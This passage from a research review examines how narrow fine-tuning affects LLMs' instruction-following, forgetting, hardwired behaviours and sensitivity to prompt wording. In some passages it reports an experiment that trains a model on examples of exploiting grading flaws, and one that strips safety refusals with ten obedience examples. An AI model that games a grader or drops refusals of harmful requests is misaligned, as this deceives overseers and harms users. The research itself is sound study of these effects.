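Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, found no significant loss of general instruction-following. They trained three chat models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with an added instruction to use or ignore a particular feature of the text. This instruction could change the correct label. GPT-4o rated the models' answers to 500 unrelated prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. After training, the average rating went from 3.51 to 3.45 for Llama-3.1-8B, stayed at 3.65 for Mistral-7B, and went from 3.46 to 3.50 for Vicuna-13B.

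A collapse like the one in Shi and colleagues' experiment would have been obvious, though a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a smaller change. It is less clear what protected the models, because Lamb and colleagues varied the instructions in training but also used LoRA and stopped training early, based on the loss on held-out examples. They didn't run the 500 prompts on a model trained without the varied instructions. They also report that MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the models started at about 30% on a test where guessing gets 25%, so scores had little room to fall.

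*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a case closer to the film-review classifier. Qwen3-8B scored 0.854 on IFEval before training on 42,000 cyber-harm classification examples with one-token answers, and 0.856 afterward. These answers were much shorter than the biomedical answers that did so much damage, so short training answers don't always make a model terse in general. However, the paper's conclusion is about mixing classification data with instruction-following data, and if the training set contained general examples, they may have helped.

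Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that narrow training can even create general instruction-following. They used two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, which had been trained to predict text but not instruction-tuned. They trained copies on a single kind of task and then gave them ordinary requests. A language model compared each answer with one from an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

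| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python snippets | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The poetry model produced an ordinary prose explanation when asked how US states got their names, but the chess model produced a chess game, as it did for almost every request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games nearly always begin with one of very few moves.

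Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, also concluded that fine-tuning base models on a task doesn't hurt instruction-following, but they meant only that the fine-tuned models did about as well on the tested tasks with a plain written instruction as with the training format. This measures robustness to rewording. In the same study, training on classification lowered scores on generation tasks, such as writing summaries, by 61.4% on average, so fine-tuning did harm some of the models' other abilities.

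### Starting model, data and learning rate

Different starting points explain most of the apparent conflict between Hewitt and colleagues' results and Shi and colleagues'. A base model has very little instruction-following to lose. The poetry model did much better than the base model but much worse than the instruction-tuned one, and a fall from the instruction-tuned model's level to the poetry model's would count as severe damage. Narrow training could plausibly raise a base model and lower an instruction-tuned one towards the same middling level. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can't explain the difference in results, because both teams adjusted all the weights and used a rate of $10^{-5}$ (Hewitt and colleagues used a lower one for OLMo).

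The effect of task training probably depends partly on how similar the training prompts are to later requests. Hewitt and colleagues found that their maths model answered very maths-like questions in the style of its training answers, but its answers to most other requests showed only small traces of that style, such as four hash signs and a number at the end. Shi and colleagues trained on ordinary chatbot questions, so one would expect the effects to spread widely. By contrast, a prompt that asks a model to classify possible cyber harm looks quite different from a request for a letter.

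The other is whether the prompt specifies the form of the answer. An instruction-tuned model asked to answer "positive" or "negative" will usually give one word already, so training on one-word answers needn't change its general style. But if a model would normally answer a biomedical question with several paragraphs, training it on single-sentence answers pushes it towards brevity that the prompt didn't ask for. Wu and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, because their prompts did tell the model to extract a specific piece of text or to summarise in a few sentences, and it still lost much of its ability to follow other instructions. Their three training datasets contained about 510,000 examples, so the amount of training may have mattered more there.

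The learning rate is the easiest of these factors to change. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derived a limit on how much one step of training can harm older abilities. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ the model's current loss on the new examples, the increase in the loss on old tasks satisfies

$$
\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1 \, \eta \sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2 \, \eta^2 \mathcal{L}
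$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. The argument is that a higher loss allows a larger gradient, and a larger gradient moves the weights further. Large steps are therefore riskiest at the start, when the new answers are still unlikely. This is only an upper limit, and a step may do much less harm or none.

Prashant and colleagues tested the idea by teaching models facts about 200 invented authors. Their method, FINCH, makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$, so the rate starts low and rises as the loss falls.

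| Training | Qwen3-4B: task accuracy | Qwen3-4B: IFEval change | Llama-3-8B: task accuracy | Llama-3-8B: IFEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.4 | 83.3% | −21.7 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | +3.1 | 69.5% | −6.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.1 | 82.0% | −15.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.5 | 84.3% | 0.0 |

Lowering the learning rate alone avoided most of the damage but also removed about half of the gain on the task. FINCH preserved both instruction-following and the task gain, which suggests that much of the IFEval loss is avoidable when a model learns these facts.

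*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports better results for small learning rates, finding that they can greatly reduce losses in general capabilities with comparable performance on the task. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since Prashant and colleagues deliberately chose ones that required the model to learn a lot of unfamiliar material, such as invented names and facts. The number of steps matters too. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that low rates reduce forgetting but need substantially more steps to learn the new material, so a comparison after a fixed number of steps can understate how well the model learns at a low rate.

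A smaller learning rate can also harm instruction-following more. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports short training runs on Qwen3-14B-Base in which IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but to 40.5% at $10^{-5}$. A second pass through the data at the lower rate barely helped. The model also learned less maths at the lower rate. One possible explanation is that some losses are temporary and the model trained at the lower rate hadn't yet recovered.

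LoRA's results are also mixed. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, it roughly halved the average IFEval loss, to about 24 points (calculated from the scores of the six runs), but the models learned only a third as much of the task. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment, models learned nearly as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B's instruction-following suffered nearly as much. Some of LoRA's apparent protection may come from the models learning less of the task.

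### Erased or only unexpressed?

A lower score after fine-tuning can mean that training has destroyed an ability, or that the ability remains in the weights but the model no longer uses it. The difference matters because an unused ability may be easy to restore. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by changing the prompt, retraining the model briefly, and intervening on its weights.

Changing the prompt is the simplest approach. According to a summary in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Kotha and colleagues explain forgetting through the model's implicit inference about its task. The weights are the same under both prompts, so if an ability returns, training can't have erased it. A failure to restore the ability is much weaker evidence that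 training erased it, since another prompt might have worked.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

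Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions didn't contain the tested facts, so retraining could remind the model how to answer but couldn't teach it the answers. Accuracy on the tested half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model as it stood after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% when they retrained it as it stood at the end. Almost all of the knowledge had survived the new training, so Zheng and colleagues call the earlier drop in accuracy spurious forgetting.

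They also tried something closer to instruction-following. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient cut its score for refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is a weaker test, because the ten refusals demonstrated the behaviour the test measured. Ten examples seem very unlikely to have rebuilt thorough safety training from nothing, but they may have taught the model a crude habit of refusing.

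Palit and colleagues found that a model can recover forgotten facts without being trained on them again. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new people whose answers overlapped with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined and did not recover again. The partial recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

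They explain this with a simplified memory in which each fact has a key, a vector that the network uses to look up the answer:

$$
k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i
$$

The part $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. Because every old key overlaps with every new one by about $\alpha$, training on new facts moves the internal representation $h_a$ of every old fact in almost the same direction:

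$$
\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha \, \bar{\delta}
$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. This common shift favours the new answers and hides the old ones, but it leaves the differences between the old facts largely intact. Once the model has learned the new facts, a normalisation step in the network makes the shift a hindrance, and further training partly reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the lasting decline. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

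The terse style in Shi and colleagues' models resembles such a common shift, since it affected letters, maths solutions and programs alike. The stable MMLU scores also fit the idea that much of the ability remained, as does Hewitt and colleagues' finding about base models. These models gave the correct response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to a different instruction about as often as instruction-tuned models did. Three handwritten rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. The rules gradually increased the probability of ending the answer, adjusted the probabilities of 15 words and discouraged repetition. If adjustments this small can bring out instruction-following, fine-tuning may also be able to hide it without changing the model much.

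Some losses are probably real, though. Marek and colleagues found that models close to their capacity can't learn new information without overwriting old knowledge. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment, standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's MMLU score by 19.6 points, so scores on knowledge benchmarks aren't always preserved as well as they were for Shi and colleagues.

The evidence for hidden abilities is also stronger for facts than for following instructions. A developer could adapt Zheng and colleagues' method to test instruction-following. They would briefly retrain a model whose IFEval score had fallen sharply, using general instructions that included length limits and lists but no lower-case or closing-phrase constraints. If the model then obeyed lower-case and closing-phrase constraints as well as it had before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning must have left most of that ability in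 place.

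## Why does a fine-tuned model keep its trained behaviour when the instruction changes?

Hardwiring in some older models seems to happen because the model has learned the form of its training answers too thoroughly. More recent experiments, however, have produced hardwiring in a model that already gave answers of the right form and obeyed the instruction in question.

### Learning the form of the answer first

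In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. mT5 had no instruction tuning, so for other tasks they put a worked example in the prompt to show the model what to do.

After 300 training steps, the model answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it answered over 99% of English-to-German translation prompts the same way. Wang and colleagues call this format specialization, where format means whatever the training answers have in common, such as their length, language, punctuation or capitalization. Shi and colleagues' models gave short answers after training on brief facts, which looks like a milder case.

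To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues made a copy of the dataset with shuffled labels. The labels no longer had anything to do with the sentences, so all that remained to learn was that answers are "True" or "False". They then compared the training gradient on the real data, $g$, with the gradient on the shuffled data, $g_{\text{format}}$:

$$
\cos(g, g_{\text{format}}) = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{format}} \rVert}
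$$

A value of 1 means both datasets push the weights in the same direction. The value was close to 1 at the first step, so the real training was almost entirely format training at that point. By step 400, when nearly all the trivia answers were "True" or "False", the value had dropped to about 0.2.

This order makes sense given the loss. Suppose a pretrained model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.5% each, because it expects some other kind of text. Its loss on the right label is then about 5.3. Learning to answer "True" or "False" at random lowers the loss to 0.69, and learning which answer is correct can reduce it by at most another 0.69.

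Wang and colleagues' remedy, ProMoT, is also a test of their explanation. It uses a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input as words would be. They first train only the soft prompt and freeze the model, hoping that the soft prompt will learn the format. They then freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it still attached. When the model later has to do a task with a different format, they remove the soft prompt.

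| Test (one worked example in the prompt, except for the trained task) | Original mT5 | Standard fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained true/false task | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Another task in the same format | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| Trivia questions | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Summaries of news articles | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| English–German translation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

(The tasks use different scoring scales, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

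Standard fine-tuning wiped out performance on the tasks with other formats and improved it on the one with the same format, as the explanation predicts. With ProMoT, the model did as well on the trained task as with standard fine-tuning and kept most of its performance on the others. The two-stage order was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the trivia score fell to 0.8, and using a fixed random soft prompt did no better. Adding an ordinary worked example to every training prompt didn't help either.

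One weakness of this test is that the soft prompt learned much more than the format. With the model frozen, the soft prompt reached 91.3% on the true/false task, which left the model little to learn in the second stage. Perhaps ProMoT did less damage only because it changed the weights less.

The translation results count against that. Wang and colleagues also trained mT5 on English–French translation, and ProMoT raised its English–German score from 4.0 to 15.5 and its English–Romanian score from 1.8 to 18.5, so the second stage must have changed the weights in a useful way. With four worked examples in the prompt, standard fine-tuning on the same data lowered the English–German score from 8.8 to 0.2, which is about what a model would score if it had become good at translation but always translated into French.

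ProMoT deliberately makes the trained format conditional on the soft prompt instead of hardwiring it into the model. The model uses the format when the soft prompt is present and mostly doesn't when it is absent, but it can use what it learned about translation either way.

### Training a model to do what it already did

In format specialization, the model starts out giving the wrong kind of answer, so training has a large loss to reduce. A chat model that already answers in the required form has much less to learn about format. In 2026, a team of researchers reported experiments in which the model, usually the large chat model Qwen3-235B, already obeyed the instruction before training.

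In one experiment, a training prompt contained an instruction to respond according to the metadata, the tag [lang: English], and an everyday question, such as how to make a cake. Every training prompt had the same tag, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in English. The model could fit this data either by continuing to obey the tag or by always answering in English. After training, the researchers changed the tag to [lang: Spanish]. The model answered in English, whereas before training it would have answered in Spanish.

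In the settings where the team used another model's answers in this way, Qwen already showed the desired behaviour on at least 95% of the training prompts before fine-tuning, and the rate didn't rise during training. GPT-4o mini would also have obeyed the Spanish tag. So fine-tuning gave Qwen a habit that neither the original Qwen nor the model it was imitating had.

The outcome varied a lot with the details:

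| Instruction in training | Later instruction | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Tag: English | Tag: Spanish | Answered in English |
| Tag: Spanish | Tag: English | Obeyed |
| Tag: English, French or German | Tag: Spanish | Obeyed |
| Tag: English, British English or Scottish English | Tag: Spanish | Answered in some form of English |
| Solve the maths problem correctly | Make at least one arithmetic mistake | Solved it correctly |
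| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentioned plants |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Obeyed |

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* reports an independent case. When a harm classifier was asked whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" when the input contained the kinds of harm in its training data. Before training, the model would have answered correctly.

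One possible explanation is that the training damaged Qwen. To guard against this, the team initially counted a run as hardwired only if the model kept more than 90% of its original MMLU score. This is a weak safeguard, because Shi and colleagues found that a model can keep its MMLU score while its instruction-following collapses.

The team later also required a model to keep more than 90% of its performance on Olympiads, a set of difficult maths problems, and on FollowBench, a test of instruction-following. Hardwiring still occurred under this stricter criterion, and most of the general conclusions stayed the same. The main change was that self-distillation (training a model on its own answers) looked more effective, because it did less damage to other abilities.

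So a model can stop following one kind of instruction while still following most others. Some runs caused wider damage, especially at high learning rates, but training on as few as ten answers from the initial model or a weaker one often restored performance on the affected benchmark. The abilities were probably still in the weights, as the facts were in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

The team chose the settings by hand, so the share of settings with hardwiring doesn't estimate how often developers will encounter it. Across ten repeats of the same training with the examples in a different order, the number of steps before obedience fell to 50% varied enough that the team gave it a fourfold margin of error. Differences between broad groups of settings are therefore more reliable than small differences between individual settings.

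### Which instructions the model stopped obeying

The clearest pattern involved flag prompts, which state a rule with two branches and then give the value that determines which branch applies. One prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if $x$ was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise, then gave a value of $x$. In training, $x$ was always below 0.9. Afterwards, the model nearly always wrote like a seven-year-old, even when $x$ was above 0.9. It made little difference whether the rule used a number, a flag set to 0 or 1, or the current year.

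Hardwiring depended on the form of the prompt as well as the behaviour being trained. The flag prompts gave a rule for each of two behaviours and a flag to choose between them. When the team converted these into plain prompts that asked for the same behaviours directly, without mentioning the other branch, hardwiring became much less common. Changing from plain prompts to flag prompts could have the opposite effect. With plain instructions, a model trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats on request. With flag prompts covering both animals, training at a high learning rate could make the model mention elephants whatever the flag.

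Flag prompts may be so vulnerable because the training prompt and the later prompt are nearly identical, sometimes differing in a single digit. An experiment on cheating supports this. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on 1,073 examples of exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, then tested whether it would do so when told not to. An explicit instruction to cheat in the training prompts greatly reduced cheating later, but a flag that switched cheating on and off was no better than no instruction. When the team reworded or deleted the later prompt, the flag version worked about as well as the others. Swapping the order or numbering of the flag prompt's two branches helped moderately.

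The trained habit therefore depended partly on how closely the later prompt resembled the training prompt, which makes this a mixture of hardwiring and conditionalization. One caveat is that Qwen3-30B didn't reliably cheat on request before training, so the training also taught it something new.

Varying the training instructions helped the model follow new ones, but only when it had to use the instructions to get the training answers right. This was the case with English, French and German tags, and the model went on to obey a Spanish tag that it hadn't seen in training. Tags naming three varieties of English didn't have this effect, since a model that always writes English gets most of each answer right without using the tag. Telling the model in training that other prompts might ask for something else had no noticeable effect, and neither did mixing in unrelated instruction data, which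 a later section discusses.

Other contrasts are harder to explain. Training on English tags made the model ignore Spanish ones, but training on Spanish tags didn't make it ignore English ones. Qwen may fall back on English because it has probably seen far more English than Spanish, but the team thought of this explanation only after seeing the result and didn't find it satisfying. The language of the instruction also matters. In a related experiment with the whole flag rule written in Spanish, training at a high learning rate did teach the model to answer in Spanish regardless of the flag.

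Larger Qwen models were more prone to hardwiring than smaller ones, contrary to the team's expectation. The team isn't fully confident in this trend because the best learning rate might depend on model size, which would weaken the comparison. Still, the result gives developers no reason to expect a larger model to avoid the problem.

The learning rate had a larger effect than step size alone would explain. If the rate only set how far each step moved the weights, a ten times lower rate would need about ten times as many steps to produce the same change. In several settings, the team trained at the lower rate for at least six times longer than this rule suggests, and in some for about fifty times longer. The model still followed the changed instruction much more often than after the high-rate run. Data that causes a great deal of hardwiring of the trained behaviour at a high learning rate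 may therefore cause little at a modest one.

The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers caused hardwiring most reliably, and the result depended on which model wrote the answers. Self-distillation and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, caused it less often.

### Could weight decay remove an unused instruction?

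The team's first candidate explanation is regularization, meaning any pressure during training towards simpler or smaller weights. A simple regression shows how this could work. Suppose the correct answer is

$$
y = x + 2f
$$

where $x$ is the input and $f$ is a flag that is either 0 or 1. The model predicts $\hat{y} = ax + bf$. It starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so it reads the flag perfectly. Now train it further on examples where $f$ is always 0. With a squared-error loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, the gradient for the flag's weight is

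$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = (\hat{y} - y)\,f = 0
$$

The data fit every value of $b$ equally well, so $b$ stays at 2 unless something else changes it. The model will still answer correctly when $f$ is 1.

Weight decay changes this. It's a common form of regularization that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the flag's weight after $t$ steps is

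$$
b_t = 2\,(1 - \eta\lambda)^t
$$

If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, then $b$ falls to 0.74 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after 5,000. Decay also shrinks $a$, but training on the data counteracts this, and $a$ settles at about 0.99 if the average of $x^2$ is 1. Training performance is nearly unchanged, but if the flag is set to 1 after 5,000 steps, the model outputs roughly $x$ instead of $x + 2$.

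In this version, the model only loses the flag's effect. A small change makes the example more like the English tag, which is present in every training prompt. Let $f$ always be 1 in training, and add a constant $c$ that starts at 0, so that $\hat{y} = ax + bf + c$. Any combination with $b + c = 2$ fits the data. Weight decay penalizes $b^2 + c^2$, which is 4 at the start but only 2 when $b$ and $c$ are both 1, so it moves about half of the flag's effect into the constant. If the flag is later set to 0, the model outputs about $x + 1$ instead of $x$, so about half of the trained behaviour remains even with the flag off.

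The example also shows why varied training prompts would help. If $f$ is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, a wrong value of $b$ produces errors, and the gradient corrects them.

However, weight decay is unlikely to have caused the hardwiring in Qwen. The team used LoRA, which trains only a correction to the original weights. This correction is the product $BA$ in the notation of *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines. Decay on $B$ and $A$ shrinks the correction towards zero, which pulls the model back towards its initial version. In the regression, this is like writing $b = 2 + u$ and training only $u$, which starts at 0. Decay would then hold $b$ at 2 and protect the flag.

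The training may not have used any weight decay. The team appears to have used Tinker, and North-Shore-AI's documentation for an unofficial Tinker client, *Tinkex.Types.AdamParams*, lists a default weight decay of 0, the same as in the official software.

Regularization can take other forms, such as random variation between batches, which might wear away a mechanism that training doesn't use. But the team objects that a large model has many abilities that a set of everyday questions doesn't exercise, and most of them survived. Regularization alone, in any form, doesn't explain why a model should lose the ability to obey one tag before it loses the ability to solve olympiad problems.

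### Does the fixed habit lower the loss?

A second explanation is that ignoring the instruction helps the model fit the training answers. Perhaps Qwen, told to answer in normal capitals, still gives a small probability to a reply in all capitals because the prompt mentions capitals. Ignoring the instruction would remove that mistake and slightly lower the loss. To make this precise, the team suggests deleting the instruction from the training prompts and checking whether the initial model's loss on the training answers goes down. If it does, the trained model may later behave as though similar instructions weren't there.

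Format specialization fits this explanation well, since learning the format was by far the fastest way for mT5 to lower its loss. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, mostly on invented facts about a single topic. The average difference in activations carried information about the training topic, even on the first few words of unrelated web text. Adding a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its training data in reply to ordinary requests.

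Minder and colleagues suspected that a constant shift of this kind lowers the loss because every training example shares the same topic. To test this, they removed the shift and kept everything else:

$$
\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}
$$

Here $h$ is the activation before or after fine-tuning, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ projects an activation onto $\bar{\delta}$. The loss on the training data rose in all three models they tested, so the shift had been helping on that data. On unrelated text, the loss fell in two of the models and rose slightly in the third, about as much as when they replaced activations along other directions.

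A shift that is always present would push a model towards its trained behaviour regardless of the prompt, so it is a plausible cause of hardwiring. But Minder and colleagues didn't test whether removing the shift makes a model follow a changed instruction. A shift towards a topic such as baking also differs from a failure to respond to a language tag.

Self-distillation is the harder case for any explanation based on loss. When a model samples its own answers, the average gradient on them is zero:

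$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid I, x)\right]
= \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid I, x)
= \nabla_\theta 1 = 0
$$

with $I$ again standing for the instruction. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so raising the probability of every answer in proportion to how often it occurs changes nothing. The initial model already has the lowest expected loss that any model could have on this data. If it occasionally slips into capitals, its own samples contain the same slips, and there is nothing to gain by removing them. (This assumes that the developer samples from the model's normal probabilities and keeps every answer.)

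Yet self-distillation still caused hardwiring in some settings, so the team concludes that lower loss can't be the general explanation. The model could lower its loss on a finite set of samples by memorising them, but memorising particular answers about cakes doesn't obviously require it to ignore a language tag. The team also didn't find a strong relationship between the shape of the loss curve and hardwiring when they trained on another model's answers. Loss reduction may still help explain why those answers were more effective than the model's own at causing hardwiring.

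### Drift and "saving work"

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that when Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers to general chat prompts, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate they tried. They suggest this happens because the gradient is zero only on average. Each batch contains a limited number of answers, which differ by chance from the model's true distribution, so each step moves the weights a little. Once the weights have moved, the answers in the fixed dataset no longer quite match what the model would produce.

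This suggests that the team's results may have a more general explanation, in which most training of this kind weakens instruction-following and hardwiring is just where the damage happens to show. This would also explain why varied tags protect the model. Once the weights have drifted, training on the old answers pushes the model back towards its original behaviour on the training prompts, but not on other prompts unless they rely on the same mechanism. With three different languages in training, damage to the mechanism that reads the tag would cause errors on the training prompts, and training would correct it.

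But a general loss of instruction-following doesn't fit the evidence very well. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the team saw many cases of hardwiring, yet IFEval scores held up too well for such a loss to be the likely cause. A general loss also wouldn't favour any particular wrong behaviour. It might explain why a model that can no longer read the tag falls back on English, but a damaged model told to mention animals would be expected to mention nothing in particular. If it mentions plants instead, it must have learned to do so from its training data.

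The team's third idea is that a model learns a fixed behaviour when this is easier than reading the instruction. If every prompt asks for English, the model can always write English without reading the tag. If the tag varies between English, French and German, the model has to read it anyway, and following a Spanish tag takes little extra work. This idea correctly predicts the results for both sets of three tags and for flags in general. It doesn't depend on a lower loss, so self-distillation doesn't refute it.

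The team calls this idea a fuzzy heuristic, and it is weak because nobody has said what the work consists of or how training would reduce it. A model imitating GPT-4o mini has to match its word choice throughout the answer, and it's unclear whether ignoring the tag makes this any easier. Without a way to measure work, we can't use the idea to predict that plants and animals would differ from elephants and cats.

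They suspect that no short theory can explain all the results, because small changes in a prompt's meaning can reverse the outcome. They do trust the broader trends, such as the effects of flags and of varied instructions. To find out what happens in an individual case, a developer would have to train the model and try the changed instruction.

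## Does task training make a model more or less sensitive to rewording?

Training a model on one fixed instruction often makes it less sensitive to rewording of that instruction, at least if it was sensitive before training. The trained model may still do best with its exact training prompt, and developers are more likely to notice this than the drop in sensitivity. Published accounts of the effect therefore appear to conflict more than the underlying measurements do.

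Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAFT* that fine-tuning often makes a model less robust, because small changes to the prompt can significantly lower its performance. They propose varying the prompts during training. But in their own results, training with a fixed prompt made accuracy vary less with wording. Across 50 prompts that the model hadn't seen in training, the variation averaged 8.38 points before this training and 4.78 points afterwards, and it fell on all five tests. Their complaint makes most sense if it is about the variation that remains. Choi also found that training on a single instruction sharply reduced sensitivity in small models.

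The two claims use different comparisons. Suppose a model's accuracies on three wordings of a task are 40%, 50% and 60% before training, and 82%, 84% and 92% after training with the third wording. The standard deviation has fallen from 10 points to about 5, so the model has become more robust. But a developer who has only tested the third wording will lose 10 points by switching to the first, and may well conclude that fine-tuning made the model fragile.

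### Choi's before-and-after experiment

Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge whether a passage answers a search query. The 10,000 training examples came from 5,000 queries, each paired with one relevant passage and one that nobody had judged relevant. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so the results don't show what task training does to a base model.

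Some training runs used a short instruction to decide whether the passage answers the query. Others used a longer one that defined relevance strictly and ruled out passages that only touch on the topic. Choi trained the model three times with each instruction, using different random seeds, and tested it on ten other wordings. For every test query, the model ranked 100 candidate passages by how much more likely it was to output the label "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

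| Model | Training instruction | Average score | Sensitivity $S$ | 95% interval for the change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.3745 | 0.0905 | – |
| | Short | 0.5244 | 0.0265 | −0.085 to −0.042 |
| | Long | 0.5015 | 0.0299 | −0.078 to −0.041 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.6383 | 0.0332 | – |
| | Short | 0.7240 | 0.0143 | −0.034 to −0.007 |
| | Long | 0.7096 | 0.0152 | −0.032 to −0.005 |
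| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.7096 | 0.0126 | – |
| | Short | 0.7405 | 0.0086 | −0.015 to +0.003 |
| | Long | 0.7293 | 0.0189 | −0.007 to +0.017 |

Sensitivity to rewording fell by about 70% in the smallest model and by more than half in the middle one, whichever instruction Choi used in training. In the largest model, sensitivity fell with the short instruction and rose with the long one, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

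It helps to look at where the gains went. Let $M_k$ be the initial model's score with wording $k$, and let $g_k$ be the amount that training adds to it. Then

$$
S_{\text{after}}^2 = S_{\text{before}}^2 + \operatorname{Var}(g) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(M, g)
$$

Uneven gains across wordings increase sensitivity, but if the weakest wordings gain the most, the covariance between initial score and gain is negative and can more than offset that increase. This happened at 1.7B. The initial model's worst wording was the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?" followed by the two labels. Training with the short instruction raised the score for this wording from 0.20 to 0.48, while the score for the best wording rose only from 0.48 to 0.54.

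At 8B, the initial scores for the different wordings were within 0.04 of each other, so there was little gap between weak and strong wordings for training to close, and uneven gains mattered more. If the scores had started out identical, any uneven gains would have made the model more sensitive to wording.

Neither change at 8B was reliable on its own, but the difference between them was. Sensitivity was 0.0103 higher after training with the long instruction than with the short one (95% interval 0.002 to 0.017), and the difference had the same sign for all three seeds. A third instruction, also stricter than the short one, gave almost the same result (0.0106). The intervals come from resampling the test queries, so they give little information about how much the result would vary over many more training runs.

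Sensitivity appears to rise after training with the long instruction only because of one test wording, the same bare question. The score on that wording fell from 0.702 to 0.690. Without it, sensitivity is about 0.013 both before and after training (recalculated from Choi's scores, averaged over seeds). Training with the short instruction still gives lower sensitivity on the remaining nine wordings, about 0.007. Perhaps training on long, detailed instructions makes a model a little worse at terse ones, but the two instructions also differ in how strictly they define relevance, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and strictness.

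Choi repeated the comparison on two models from other families. Gemma-2-9B's sensitivity fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with the short instruction and to 0.0083 with the long one. The direction matches Qwen3-8B and held for all three seeds, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Mistral-7B's sensitivity barely changed, from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with the short instruction and 0.0155 with the long one, so the long instruction did slightly better. Mistral-7B started out more sensitive than Qwen3-8B and still gained little robustness, which counts against any simple rule that training helps sensitive models but not steady ones.

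These scores come from label probabilities, so they may miss changes in what a model would write. They are also averages over many queries, and an average can stay steady while individual results change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tests models instruction-tuned on 48 datasets, and an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. So Choi's results are good evidence that average ranking quality became steadier in the smaller models, but results for individual queries may have become steadier by a different amount.

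### Evidence from other tasks and models

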